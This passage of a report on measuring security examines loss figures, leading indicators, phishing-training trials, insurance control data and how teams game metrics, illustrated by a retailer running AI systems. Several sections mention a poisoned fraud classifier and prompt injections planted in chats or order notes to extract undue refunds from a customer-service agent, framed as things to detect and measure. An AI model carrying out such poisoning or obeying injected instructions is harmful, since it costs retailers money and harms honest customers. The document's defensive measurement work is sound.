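The retailer should report the median, the total and the largest single loss separately, and estimate the cost of a plausible worst case. Controls can also change how losses are distributed. The $100 limit keeps any single refund small, so most of the remaining risk is that a trick works thousands of times before anyone stops it.

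### Losses depend on the response

Suppose the poisoned classifier in the earlier timeline approved $5,000 of fraudulent orders a day. It was live for 24 days before engineers rolled it back, so the retailer lost $120,000. If the retailer had contained the attack after a week, it would have lost $35,000, even though the attackers had got in just as easily. A fall in the average loss may therefore mean that staff detect and respond to attacks faster, with no improvement in prevention.

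Responding to an attack also costs money. If the retailer pays outside investigators $60,000 to find every altered record, the recorded loss from the 24-day attack rises to $180,000. A retailer that skipped the investigation would report a smaller loss and might retrain its next classifier on the same poisoned data.

A company can reasonably base its own budget on the money it loses, but that amount is a poor measure of the harm an attack caused, because some losses never appear in the company's accounts. Customers spend time disputing payments, and honest shoppers may buy elsewhere when a poisoned classifier rejects their orders. A leak of home addresses can harm customers for years at little cost to the retailer.

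Industry surveys of breach costs have similar problems. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million, based on 600 organisations. IBM leaves the largest breaches out of this average, which makes it more stable from year to year but excludes the events that may account for most of the losses. Of the 600 organisations, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application. This is not the probability that a company's AI system will be breached, because all 600 had suffered some kind of breach, and it omits breaches that nobody noticed. The AI group is also only about 78 organisations, too few to learn much about rare, very costly attacks on models. Of that group, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations lacked the same controls and had no AI breach.

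## Whether leading indicators predict fewer incidents

IBM's survey covers only breached organisations, so it cannot show whether access controls for AI prevent breaches. To find out, a researcher would record which companies have such controls, wait a year or more, and compare the breach rates of companies with and without them. The controls need to be recorded first because companies often buy them after a breach, so a survey taken afterwards could find the best controls at the companies hit hardest by attackers.

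Any leading indicator needs the same kind of test, but one company rarely has enough serious incidents for it, and Benninghoff's simulated firm would have needed centuries to accumulate them. Researchers therefore need data from many companies, including plenty that had no incident, and have to allow for each company's size and how often criminals attack it. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes incidents as the joint result of attacks, vulnerabilities and defences, and adds that defenders observe the result imperfectly. Most leading indicators concern only defences or vulnerabilities, so if attackers target some companies more than others, a simple comparison will confuse the effect of the extra attacks with the effect of whatever the indicator measures.

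The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) criticises policymakers' reliance on proxy measures and proposes harm, such as financial loss and disruption, as the main outcome to measure. Few studies measure harm. Many compare one indicator with another, which is still useful when the comparison finds no relationship.

### An experiment on phishing training

Security teams commonly report the share of staff who have completed security training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training changed behaviour at UC San Diego Health. The health system sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds during 2023 and recorded who clicked the link.

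Every employee had to take an online security course each year, and on average 83.7% were up to date. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the course and whether they clicked. Those who had finished it within the past month did no better than those who were overdue. Nobody was assigned to skip the course, so this does not show what would happen without one. But the completion rate would not have helped a manager predict who was likely to click.

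The second part was a randomised trial of training that appears immediately after a mistake. Ho and colleagues compared five groups of about 3,950 people each. When someone clicked, four of the groups saw different training pages and the fifth saw only an error message. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company could cut its reported click rate from 31% to 2% by changing the test email, and without an untrained group for comparison, it might credit the training.

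The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had not, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed the non-interactive pages showed no such benefit.

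The trial covers one employer, and a click on a harmless link is only a leading indicator of a breach. Training might also help in ways the trial did not measure, such as by getting staff to report suspicious emails sooner. Still, an earlier randomised trial with 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues cite, found no benefit either. But they also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on training had fewer incidents. The results are compatible if organisations that spend more time on training also do other security work well.

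### Forecasting breaches from outside

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tried to forecast breaches using only what anyone can observe from the internet. Their 258 features of organisations' networks included signs of mismanagement, such as misconfigured mail servers and untrusted website certificates, and measures of spam, phishing and scanning from the organisation's own addresses. The mismanagement data were from February to July 2013. The incidents, more than 1,000 from public databases, were from August 2013 to December 2014, so the indicators came before the incidents, as a test of prediction requires. A classifier trained on these features identified 90% of the victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the other organisations.

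This is impressive for data gathered without any company's cooperation, but rare events cause the same problem here as they do for alerts. The researchers' list contained 2.6 million network owners. If 1,000 had a reported incident, the classifier would flag 900 of those and about 260,000 others. Liu and colleagues believe most incidents go unreported, so some of the 260,000 would be victims too. Even so, a forecast like this is better suited to ranking companies by risk than to warning individual ones.

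Network size may account for some of the accuracy. When attackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers had to count the entire network of Linode, the city's hosting company, as the victim. A large host has more customers to hack and more servers to misconfigure, so a classifier might do well partly by recognising large networks. Two of the researchers were also affiliated with QuadMetrics, a cyber-risk company.

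*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used more data than earlier studies, covering nearly 37,000 organisations. The data came from Bitsight, which sells security ratings and employed Jacobs at the time. Organisations with more file sharing, badly configured encryption or exposed insecure services tended to have more machines in botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Edwards and colleagues adjusted the infection counts for the number of employees. However, they measured weaknesses and infections during the same year, so they did not show that the weaknesses came before the infections.

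Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a larger comparison from 2022. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations against incidents that its clients reported between 2018 and 2021. Fourteen of Bitsight's measures, including its overall rating, correlated with incidents. Of the individual measures, patching speed had the strongest correlation. Bitsight sells ratings and so benefits from this result, but Marsh McLennan did not let it see the incident data, which gives some protection against bias.

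Several of the 14 measures are not really leading, though. Botnet infections and spam from a company's machines are signs that somebody has already broken in. They may well precede an insurance claim, but they appear too late for the company to prevent the intrusion.

### What insurance claims show

Brokers can match the controls that companies report having with the claims those companies make. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares yes-or-no answers to a questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculates

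signal strength = P(incident | no control) / P(incident | control),

so a figure of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tools that manage administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
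| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The highest signal strength, 5.58 for hardening, is probably the least certain, because only 4% of companies lacked hardening. If 1,000 companies had answered and 19 of the 960 with hardening had an incident, a signal strength of 5.58 would require four or five incidents among the other 40. Three incidents would give 3.8, and six would give 7.6.

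The two patching figures are also odd, because a seven-day target for critical flaws is associated with a smaller reduction in incidents than the same target for high-severity flaws, which are less dangerous. This could be chance, or it could be that only very well-run companies set such a tight target for the less serious flaws. In that case, a yes answer is a sign of good management more than of fast patching. The question covers only the target, so a company can answer yes while missing it every month.

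Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, had a signal strength of 0.85 for administrators' accounts, meaning that companies that required it there had more incidents than those that did not. Companies that required MFA in all three situations the questionnaire covered did better, with a signal strength of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps only when a company uses it broadly. Another possible explanation is that the companies attackers target most adopted MFA first.

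Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, so the figures also reflect differences between companies in size, industry and other controls. Companies have a reason to make their answers look good, because insurers now require many of these controls. Marsh McLennan also has an interest in the result because it sells insurance and security advice, though it published the awkward MFA figures.

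*Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), an update from Marsh McLennan, reports that companies that regularly rehearsed their breach response were 13% less likely to have a material incident. This is surprising because rehearsals prepare staff to respond after an attack has succeeded. A Marsh executive suggests that planning leads to better security elsewhere in the company. Alternatively, well-run companies may both rehearse more and have fewer breaches. Training and phishing tests ranked higher than rehearsals in the same analysis, although the randomised trial found only a tiny effect.

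Yes-or-no questions also become less informative as more companies answer yes. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of companies with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% in two years. The 2025 analysis therefore focuses more on how fully companies use each control. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with detection software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. This provides some support for using monitoring coverage as a leading indicator, at least for ordinary computers.

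### Why better-defended companies can have more incidents

A company with strong defences may have more incidents than a company with weak ones. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on cyber risk, explains that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or more software updates, to more compromises. The link is spurious because the comparisons do not account for how much a company has exposed to attack and how much attackers want to get in. *STRisk* (2024), a study of breach prediction, cites one such finding, that companies investing more in IT security had a higher risk of a data breach.

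The next table shows how this can happen. In this invented example, a control cuts the risk of an incident by a fifth at any company, but large companies are more likely both to have the control and to be attacked.

| | Companies without the control | Incidents | Companies with the control | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Large | 200 | 50 (25%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
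| All | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | 1,000 | 168 (16.8%) |

Companies with the control have nearly twice as many incidents overall, even though the control reduces incidents at both small and large companies. Comparing companies of similar size would show the reduction.

A company's size can matter a great deal. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of controls and outcomes, describes research on web-hosting companies. The number of addresses and domains a host managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Security still matters, because a company cannot easily shrink to avoid attacks and 3% is about a tenth of the variation that size left unexplained. Woods and Böhme find that security indicators help explain compromises once researchers allow for threat and exposure, especially when a study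 combines several indicators.

Attackers' preferences have a similar effect. The same review of 18 studies points out that financial firms have many incidents despite investing in the best controls, because criminals target them more.

Better detection can also raise the recorded number of incidents, as it did for the retailer's quarterly count. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) analyses a survey of Canadian businesses, 18% of which reported an incident in 2021. Firms with one or two security employees were about seven percentage points more likely to report an incident than firms with none. Perhaps those employees noticed incidents that other firms missed, or perhaps firms hired them after an attack. The evidence for a difference is weak, because it was not quite significant at the usual 5% level and firms with three or more security employees hardly differed from firms with none.

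### Prediction without causation

Even when an analysis allows for size and threat, an indicator may predict incidents only because it reflects general competence. Suppose half of all companies are well run and have a 5% chance of an incident each year, while the other half have a 15% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run companies and 20% of the others hold breach rehearsals, and that rehearsals do nothing to prevent incidents. Companies that rehearse would have an incident rate of 7% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%), against 13% for companies that don't. If a regulator then made every company rehearse, the overall rate would stay at 10%.

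Edwards and colleagues found that badly configured encryption and malware infections were correlated. Badly configured encryption is unlikely to cause infections on any measurable scale, so they suggest that both have a common cause, which they call security immaturity. A company that fixed its certificates to improve its rating would probably have as much malware as before.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reports that among companies hit by ransomware, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not restore encrypted files, so having it was probably a sign that a company was better prepared in general.

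An insurer can use such an indicator to set a premium without knowing why it works, but the retailer needs to know, because it wants to spend its money on something that prevents attacks. The best-supported choices are probably patching and reducing what attackers can reach, for example by closing unneeded network services. These ranked highest across the 18 studies, and the mechanism is clear, since an attacker cannot exploit a flaw that engineers have removed. However, none of the studies was a randomised trial of companies.

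### How much carries over to AI systems

None of the studies above tests a control specific to AI systems. Marsh McLennan's 12 control categories do not include integrity checks on training data, prompt-injection tests or limits on an agent's permissions. The retailer can justify such controls by how they work and by the results of attack tests, but it has no evidence from these studies that companies with better figures for them later have fewer AI incidents.

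Some of the older evidence still applies. A thief who wants the fraud classifier's file has to break into a computer, and an outsider who wants to poison the training data usually needs somebody's account. MFA is relevant to protecting that account, since a study of Microsoft accounts in the same review found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. But patching and MFA don't stop a customer from typing an injected instruction into a chat window.

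These studies' methods would also miss many attacks on models. A wrongly issued $80 refund is too small for most companies to claim on insurance. An external scan of the retailer's network could not show whether the agent's refunds go through a separate check. Researchers tend to study controls that are easy to measure, so the lack of a result for the refund check is not evidence against it.

Models also change faster than most of what these studies measured. Liu and colleagues could use a single snapshot of each misconfiguration because networks change slowly, but a January test score for either of the retailer's models might not predict losses in June. Indicators that describe a routine, such as how soon staff rerun the attack tests after each update, should stay relevant for longer. But they could turn out like the training completion rate if staff run every test on time and just as many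 attacks succeed.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test whether leading indicators predict fewer incidents by following a large group of companies that use AI agents. At the start, they would record each company's indicators, its size, its number of conversations and what its agents are allowed to do. They would then count incidents over the following year, using the same definition of an incident for every company.

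The number of companies needed depends on how common incidents are. For a 90% chance of finding a real difference significant at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

companies, where p₁ is the yearly risk without the control and p₂ is the risk with it. Benninghoff, using an industry model, estimates that about 13% of firms have at least one breach of any kind in a year. Serious AI incidents may be much rarer, so the table also uses an assumed rate of 2%.

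| Yearly risk without the control | Reduction in risk | Companies in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 430 |
| 13% | 25% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 50% | 3,100 |
| 2% | 25% | 14,400 |

These figures are minimums. The last one would double if companies noticed only half of their incidents, and double again if size and other background factors explained half of the variation in which companies have the control. If 90% of companies already had the control, the study would need nearly three times as many companies in total as it would if half had it.

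Insurers are well placed to run such a study because they already collect questionnaires and claims. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), for example, draws on the insurer's claims from January 2024 to June 2026 and concludes that containing an attack matters far more than how often attackers try. An obvious indicator to test is therefore how quickly a company can suspend its agent's permissions. But even a very large study might only identify well-run companies.

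A randomised trial would separate the control's effect from that of general competence, and it could be much smaller if it counted frequent events. For example, a supplier that provides customer-service agents to hundreds of retailers could introduce a new refund check to them in random order over a year or two, using the retailers still waiting for it as the comparison group. Auditors who don't know which retailers have the check would then count undue refunds from the payment records. If the trial instead counted the undue refunds that retailers found, a check that also flags suspicious refunds would increase the count.

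If every retailer averaged ten undue refunds a year without the check, a trial would need to follow about 30 retailers in each group for a year to detect a 25% reduction. Real retailers would differ in how often criminals target them. If the standard deviation of their underlying rates were as large as the average, the trial would need about 300 in each group, still far fewer than the 14,400 in the table.

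Fraudsters could still distort the result. If they noticed that some agents had become harder to fool, they might move to retailers without the check, and the difference between the groups would exaggerate the check's benefit. The supplier could look for this by introducing the check to most retailers in some regions and only a few in others. If undue refunds rose among unprotected retailers in the regions where most others had the check, some of the fraud had probably moved there from protected retailers.

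## How targets distort indicators, and how to read a set of them together

A leading indicator that predicted incidents in a large study might stop doing so once managers set a target for it. A team whose budget or bonuses depend on a figure has a strong reason to make it look good, while companies in a study have little. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *When a metric becomes the mission*, a blog post by the IT reseller WWT, gives the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and applies it to security teams that aim to cover 100% of ATT&CK techniques.

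A target can get people to do useful work, and how much damage it does depends on whether staff have an easier way to meet it than improving security. Suppose the retailer logs 45 of its 50 known systems and sets a coverage target of 95%. The team could connect three more systems to logging, which might take weeks, and report 48/50, or 96%. It could also delete three unlogged systems from the inventory as "not in use" and report 45/47, also 96%. It would be even easier not to look for the 30 systems missing from the inventory.

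### Meeting a target without improving security

The U.S. Department of Justice accused Georgia Tech of choosing a flattering scope in this way. Most US defence contracts require contractors to submit a score for their compliance with security requirements. According to the lawsuit, Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its campus in December 2020, although it had no campus-wide IT system and the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment. The university's research corporation later agreed to pay $875,000 to resolve the lawsuit, and the allegations remain unproven (U.S. Department of Justice, *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*).

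Targets for closing alerts quickly have a similar weakness. An analyst can dismiss a suspicious refund as a false alarm in a minute, but might need two hours to find out which order note caused it. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that such targets push analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) to dismiss alerts instead of investigating them, according to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*. Chismon adds that counting detection rules leads to many poor rules, and that measuring log volume can create a false sense of coverage.

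Rapid7's *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022) describes a case in which the incentive also affected which alerts were generated. To triage issues quickly, analysts approved detections whose alerts they could easily dismiss as false positives and rejected those that took longer to investigate, even when a higher share of their alerts were real attacks. This is one security vendor's anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible.

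In *Mismatched SOCs*, Gwavava and Morin compared ticket figures with a manager's ratings of 11 student analysts at a university. The two rankings were almost unrelated, and the manager ranked the two analysts with the worst ticket figures second and fourth. The analyst with the fastest times handled few severe tickets and may have been choosing easy ones. But the manager mostly rated qualities such as curiosity and teamwork, not missed attacks, and the study did not compare analysts' behaviour with and without targets.

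A target for a smaller backlog gives engineers a reason to close reports of flaws without checking them. Zorz (2026), in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, reports on a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved unverified findings. Firms may instead do this because they have too many findings to check. Either way, closing a finding shrinks the backlog even if the flaw is real.

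A team with a target of fewer false alarms can meet it by raising the alert threshold. The monitor in the earlier example produced 70 true alerts and 9,999 false ones per million requests. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 40 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.7% to 3.8%, but missed attacks double from 30 to 60.

U.S. Bank did something close to this in its monitoring for money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from 2009 to 2014 the bank limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle, and hid this from its regulator. When it investigated samples of transactions that fell outside the limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions to the authorities as suspicious, and in some cases as many as 80%. The bank responded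 by stopping the tests. When it later reanalysed just six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. Its parent company accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $528 million. The bank set the limits to save money on staff, not to meet a target for precision, but the effect on missed cases would be the same.

Incident figures depend on how staff divide events into incidents. If nine incidents last two hours each and a tenth lasts 62 hours, the mean is eight hours. Recording the long one as 31 separate two-hour incidents lowers the mean to two hours. A target for fewer incidents can instead lead staff to merge several incidents into one or reclassify small ones as goodwill refunds. De Vesine and Luck (2025), two reliability engineers at the software company Datadog, warn in their talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that both mean recovery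 time and raw incident counts create perverse incentives.

The attack success rate is also easy to distort. If 40 of 400 test attacks succeed, the rate is 10%. Adding 400 old attacks that the agent has resisted for a year lowers it to 5% without fixing anything. A team may do this unintentionally, because attacks stay in the test suite after the team has blocked them. The suite is still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned, but the retailer should report the success rate for new attacks separately.

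### Making indicators harder to game

One defence is to pair each indicator with another that gets worse when someone games the first. The table gives a pair for each of the retailer's main indicators.

| Indicator | How staff could game it | Paired indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to close alerts | Dismiss them without investigation | Share of dismissed alerts that an audit finds were real attacks |
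| Precision | Raise the alert threshold | Recall on planted attacks |
| Mean time to mitigate | Split long incidents | Number of incidents |
| Number of incidents | Merge or reclassify them | Undue refunds found in the accounts |
| Attack success rate | Keep adding easy attacks | Success rate of attacks written this quarter |
| Reported coverage | Leave systems out of the inventory | Inventory completeness |

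A pair of indicators helps only if the team can't easily game both. If the monitoring team plants its own test attacks, it can choose wordings that its rules already catch, and then raise the threshold without any visible loss of recall.

For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues recommend that someone other than the data's owner collect it, if possible someone from a different part of the organisation. They accept that small organisations may not be able to do this. They also distrust incident databases to which only a few departments report. In a company with a target for fewer incidents, the departments that report nothing would look the safest.

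Separation is not enough if the team being judged still controls what it reports. The defence contractor MORSE gave itself a compliance score of 104, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. An outside audit found that MORSE had not implemented 78% of the required controls and that its real score was −142, but it kept reporting 104. MORSE later agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The retailer's auditors should therefore send their findings straight to the board.

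Audits can be small. Suppose analysts dismissed 3,000 alerts last quarter, and an auditor investigates 100 of them at random and finds four real attacks. The estimated total is 120 dismissed attacks, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 300. This interval is too wide to track small changes, but even 30 dismissed attacks would justify asking how analysts decide what to dismiss. The auditor should also sample events just below the alert threshold, as U.S. Bank did, and the monitoring team should have no power to stop the sampling.

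The retailer should also stop reporting measures that inform no decision, since staff may still work to improve them. *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 2* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) advises organisations to phase out obsolete measures and to make each person responsible for as few as possible. It suggests reviewing the set regularly and after any major event. After an event, the company can ask which existing measures could have predicted it and which were missing. However, Volume 1 says that organisations never fully retire implementation measures, because these record what exists. The retailer can follow both volumes by keeping the inventory up to date but dropping finished items from the board's report.

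A figure can also be useful to one person but harmful as a target for others. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that Chismon would let a SOC's manager track ticket counts but not report them outside the team, or arguably even to the analysts. The manager needs to know the workload to decide how many analysts to hire, and can track it without rewarding anyone for closing tickets.

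### NIST's form, filled in

NIST's form for documenting a measure makes some kinds of gaming harder because it fixes the definition before anyone sees the result. Schroeder and colleagues list 12 fields, which the retailer has filled in here for its recall on planted injections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unique ID | AGENT-04 |
| Goal | Detect attempts to obtain undue refunds from the customer-service agent |
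| Scope | Injections in chat messages, order notes and attachments sent to the live agent; excludes the fraud classifier |
| Measure | Percentage of newly written planted injections that raise an alert within 24 hours |
| Type | Effectiveness |
| Formula | Planted injections that raised an alert in time ÷ all planted injections × 100 |
| Target | At least 25% by March and 50% by June |
| Implementation evidence | List of marked test accounts and sending times, matched to alert records |
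| Time-based reference | Testers plant 200 a month; the auditor calculates the result monthly and records the model version |
| Responsible parties | Owner: head of monitoring. Collector: internal auditor. Customer: the board's risk committee |
| Data source | Testers' records and the alert database |
| Reporting format | Line chart with 95% intervals and a mark at each change of model |

The word "newly" in the measure stops the team from meeting the target with last year's attacks, and the 24-hour limit stops it from counting alerts that arrive too late to help. The retailer should add two lines of its own, one naming the paired indicator (here, the number of false alerts per day) and one naming the decision that depends on the result, such as whether to replace the input classifier.

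### GitLab's incident targets

GitLab, a company that hosts software code, publishes targets for incidents that disrupt its service. They concern reliability in general, not only attacks. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets four, where S1 and S2 are the two most serious levels of incident:

| Indicator, over a rolling 30 days | Target |
|---|---|
| Median time from the start of customer impact to mitigation | Under 30 minutes |
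| Share of S1 and S2 incidents mitigated within 30 minutes | Over 80% |
| Number of incidents that took over 60 minutes to mitigate | Trend towards zero |
| Share of S1 and S2 incidents detected internally | Over 80% |

These indicators work fairly well as a set. The count of incidents over 60 minutes covers the slow cases that the median misses. It also includes all severity levels, so staff who downgraded a two-hour incident from S2 to S3 would remove it from the two percentages but not from the count. GitLab includes cancelled and merged incidents if they have a resolution time, so staff can't improve the figures by cancelling an awkward incident.

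The definitions still leave gaps. If nobody enters the time when customer impact began, the duration is measured from when someone declares the incident. Suppose a fault affects customers from 10:00, an engineer declares an incident at 10:25, and the fix is in place at 10:50. The incident lasted 50 minutes, but if the impact time is blank, it counts as 25 and meets the target. Unresolved incidents are not counted at all.

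GitLab wants its own systems to detect most serious incidents before a customer reports them, but its formula checks only that an alert came no later than the creation of the incident record. If a customer reports a fault at 10:00, an alert fires at 10:10 and an engineer opens the record at 10:12, the incident counts as internally detected. The rule can also be too strict, because it does not count detection by an employee who notices a fault before any alert. There is no sign that GitLab's staff exploit these gaps, and publishing the definitions makes the gaps easier to find.

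### Two quarters of the retailer's dashboard

A set of indicators can mislead even when no one is gaming them. Suppose the retailer spends a quarter looking for unknown systems and connecting more of them to its monitoring.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Systems known | 50 | 72 |
| Systems logged | 45 | 54 |
| Reported coverage | 90% | 75% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 24 |
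| Median dwell time | 6 days | 9 days |

All three headline figures (coverage, incidents and dwell time) got worse, but if 80 systems existed throughout, true coverage rose from 56% to 68%. The team may have recorded more incidents because it detected a larger share of them, and dwell time may have risen because it found old intrusions. A bonus based on these headline figures would have rewarded the team for searching less.

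The same figures could also mean that security declined. The retailer may have installed many new systems during the quarter. With 54 systems logged, true coverage fell if the total grew beyond 96, since 54/96 equals 45/80. Attackers may also have become more successful. If 6% of 1,000 attempts succeed and the retailer detects 40% of those, it records 24 incidents, the same number as with a 4% success rate and 60% detection. Dwell time may have risen because attackers hid better or analysts were slower.

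We need more than the dashboard to tell these readings apart. For example, installation dates for the 22 newly found systems would show how many are really new. The next table shows what to expect from the other checks under each reading, assuming the test attacks resemble real ones.

| Observation | First quarter | Second quarter, if security improved | Second quarter, if it declined |
|---|---|---|---|
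| Successes in 2,000 repeated attack attempts | 100 | about 80 | about 120 |
| Alerts from 200 planted attacks | 80 | about 120 | about 80 |
| Incidents that outsiders reported | 8 of 20 | 5 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Intrusions that began before the quarter | 0 of 20 | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Median dwell time of the other intrusions | 6 days | 5 days | 9 days |

The repeated attack tests are strong evidence if the testers use the same attacks, number of attempts and scoring as before. Chance would typically move the number of successes by about ten, so 80 and 120 are easy to tell apart if the attempts are independent. The tests could still miss a real decline if criminals had switched to a method the suite does not include. Running a separate set of new attacks against both the current system and a saved copy of the old one would help check for this.

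The share of incidents reported by outsiders is weaker evidence because it rests on few cases. If the true share had stayed at 40%, outsiders would still report five or fewer of 24 incidents about 4% of the time, and the 40% is itself an estimate from only 20 incidents. The share can also fall because customers stop complaining.

Start dates affect both the dwell time and the incident count. If six of the 24 intrusions began before the second quarter, only 18 belong to it. At 60% detection, those 18 suggest about 30 compromises that quarter, rather than the 40 suggested by all 24. If the team found the earlier six on newly connected systems, that supports the view that better coverage revealed them, but if they were on systems the retailer had logged all along, its monitoring had missed them for weeks.

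The checks may not fully support either reading. For example, 1,500 attempts with a 4% success rate and 40% detection also produce 24 recorded incidents. In that case the defences improved and the monitoring did not, but the retailer suffered 60 compromises instead of 50 because criminals attacked it more often. The team would see the better defences in the attack tests and the unchanged monitoring in the planted attacks. Whatever the results, 18 of the 72 known systems still have no logs, so the team can start by connecting those.
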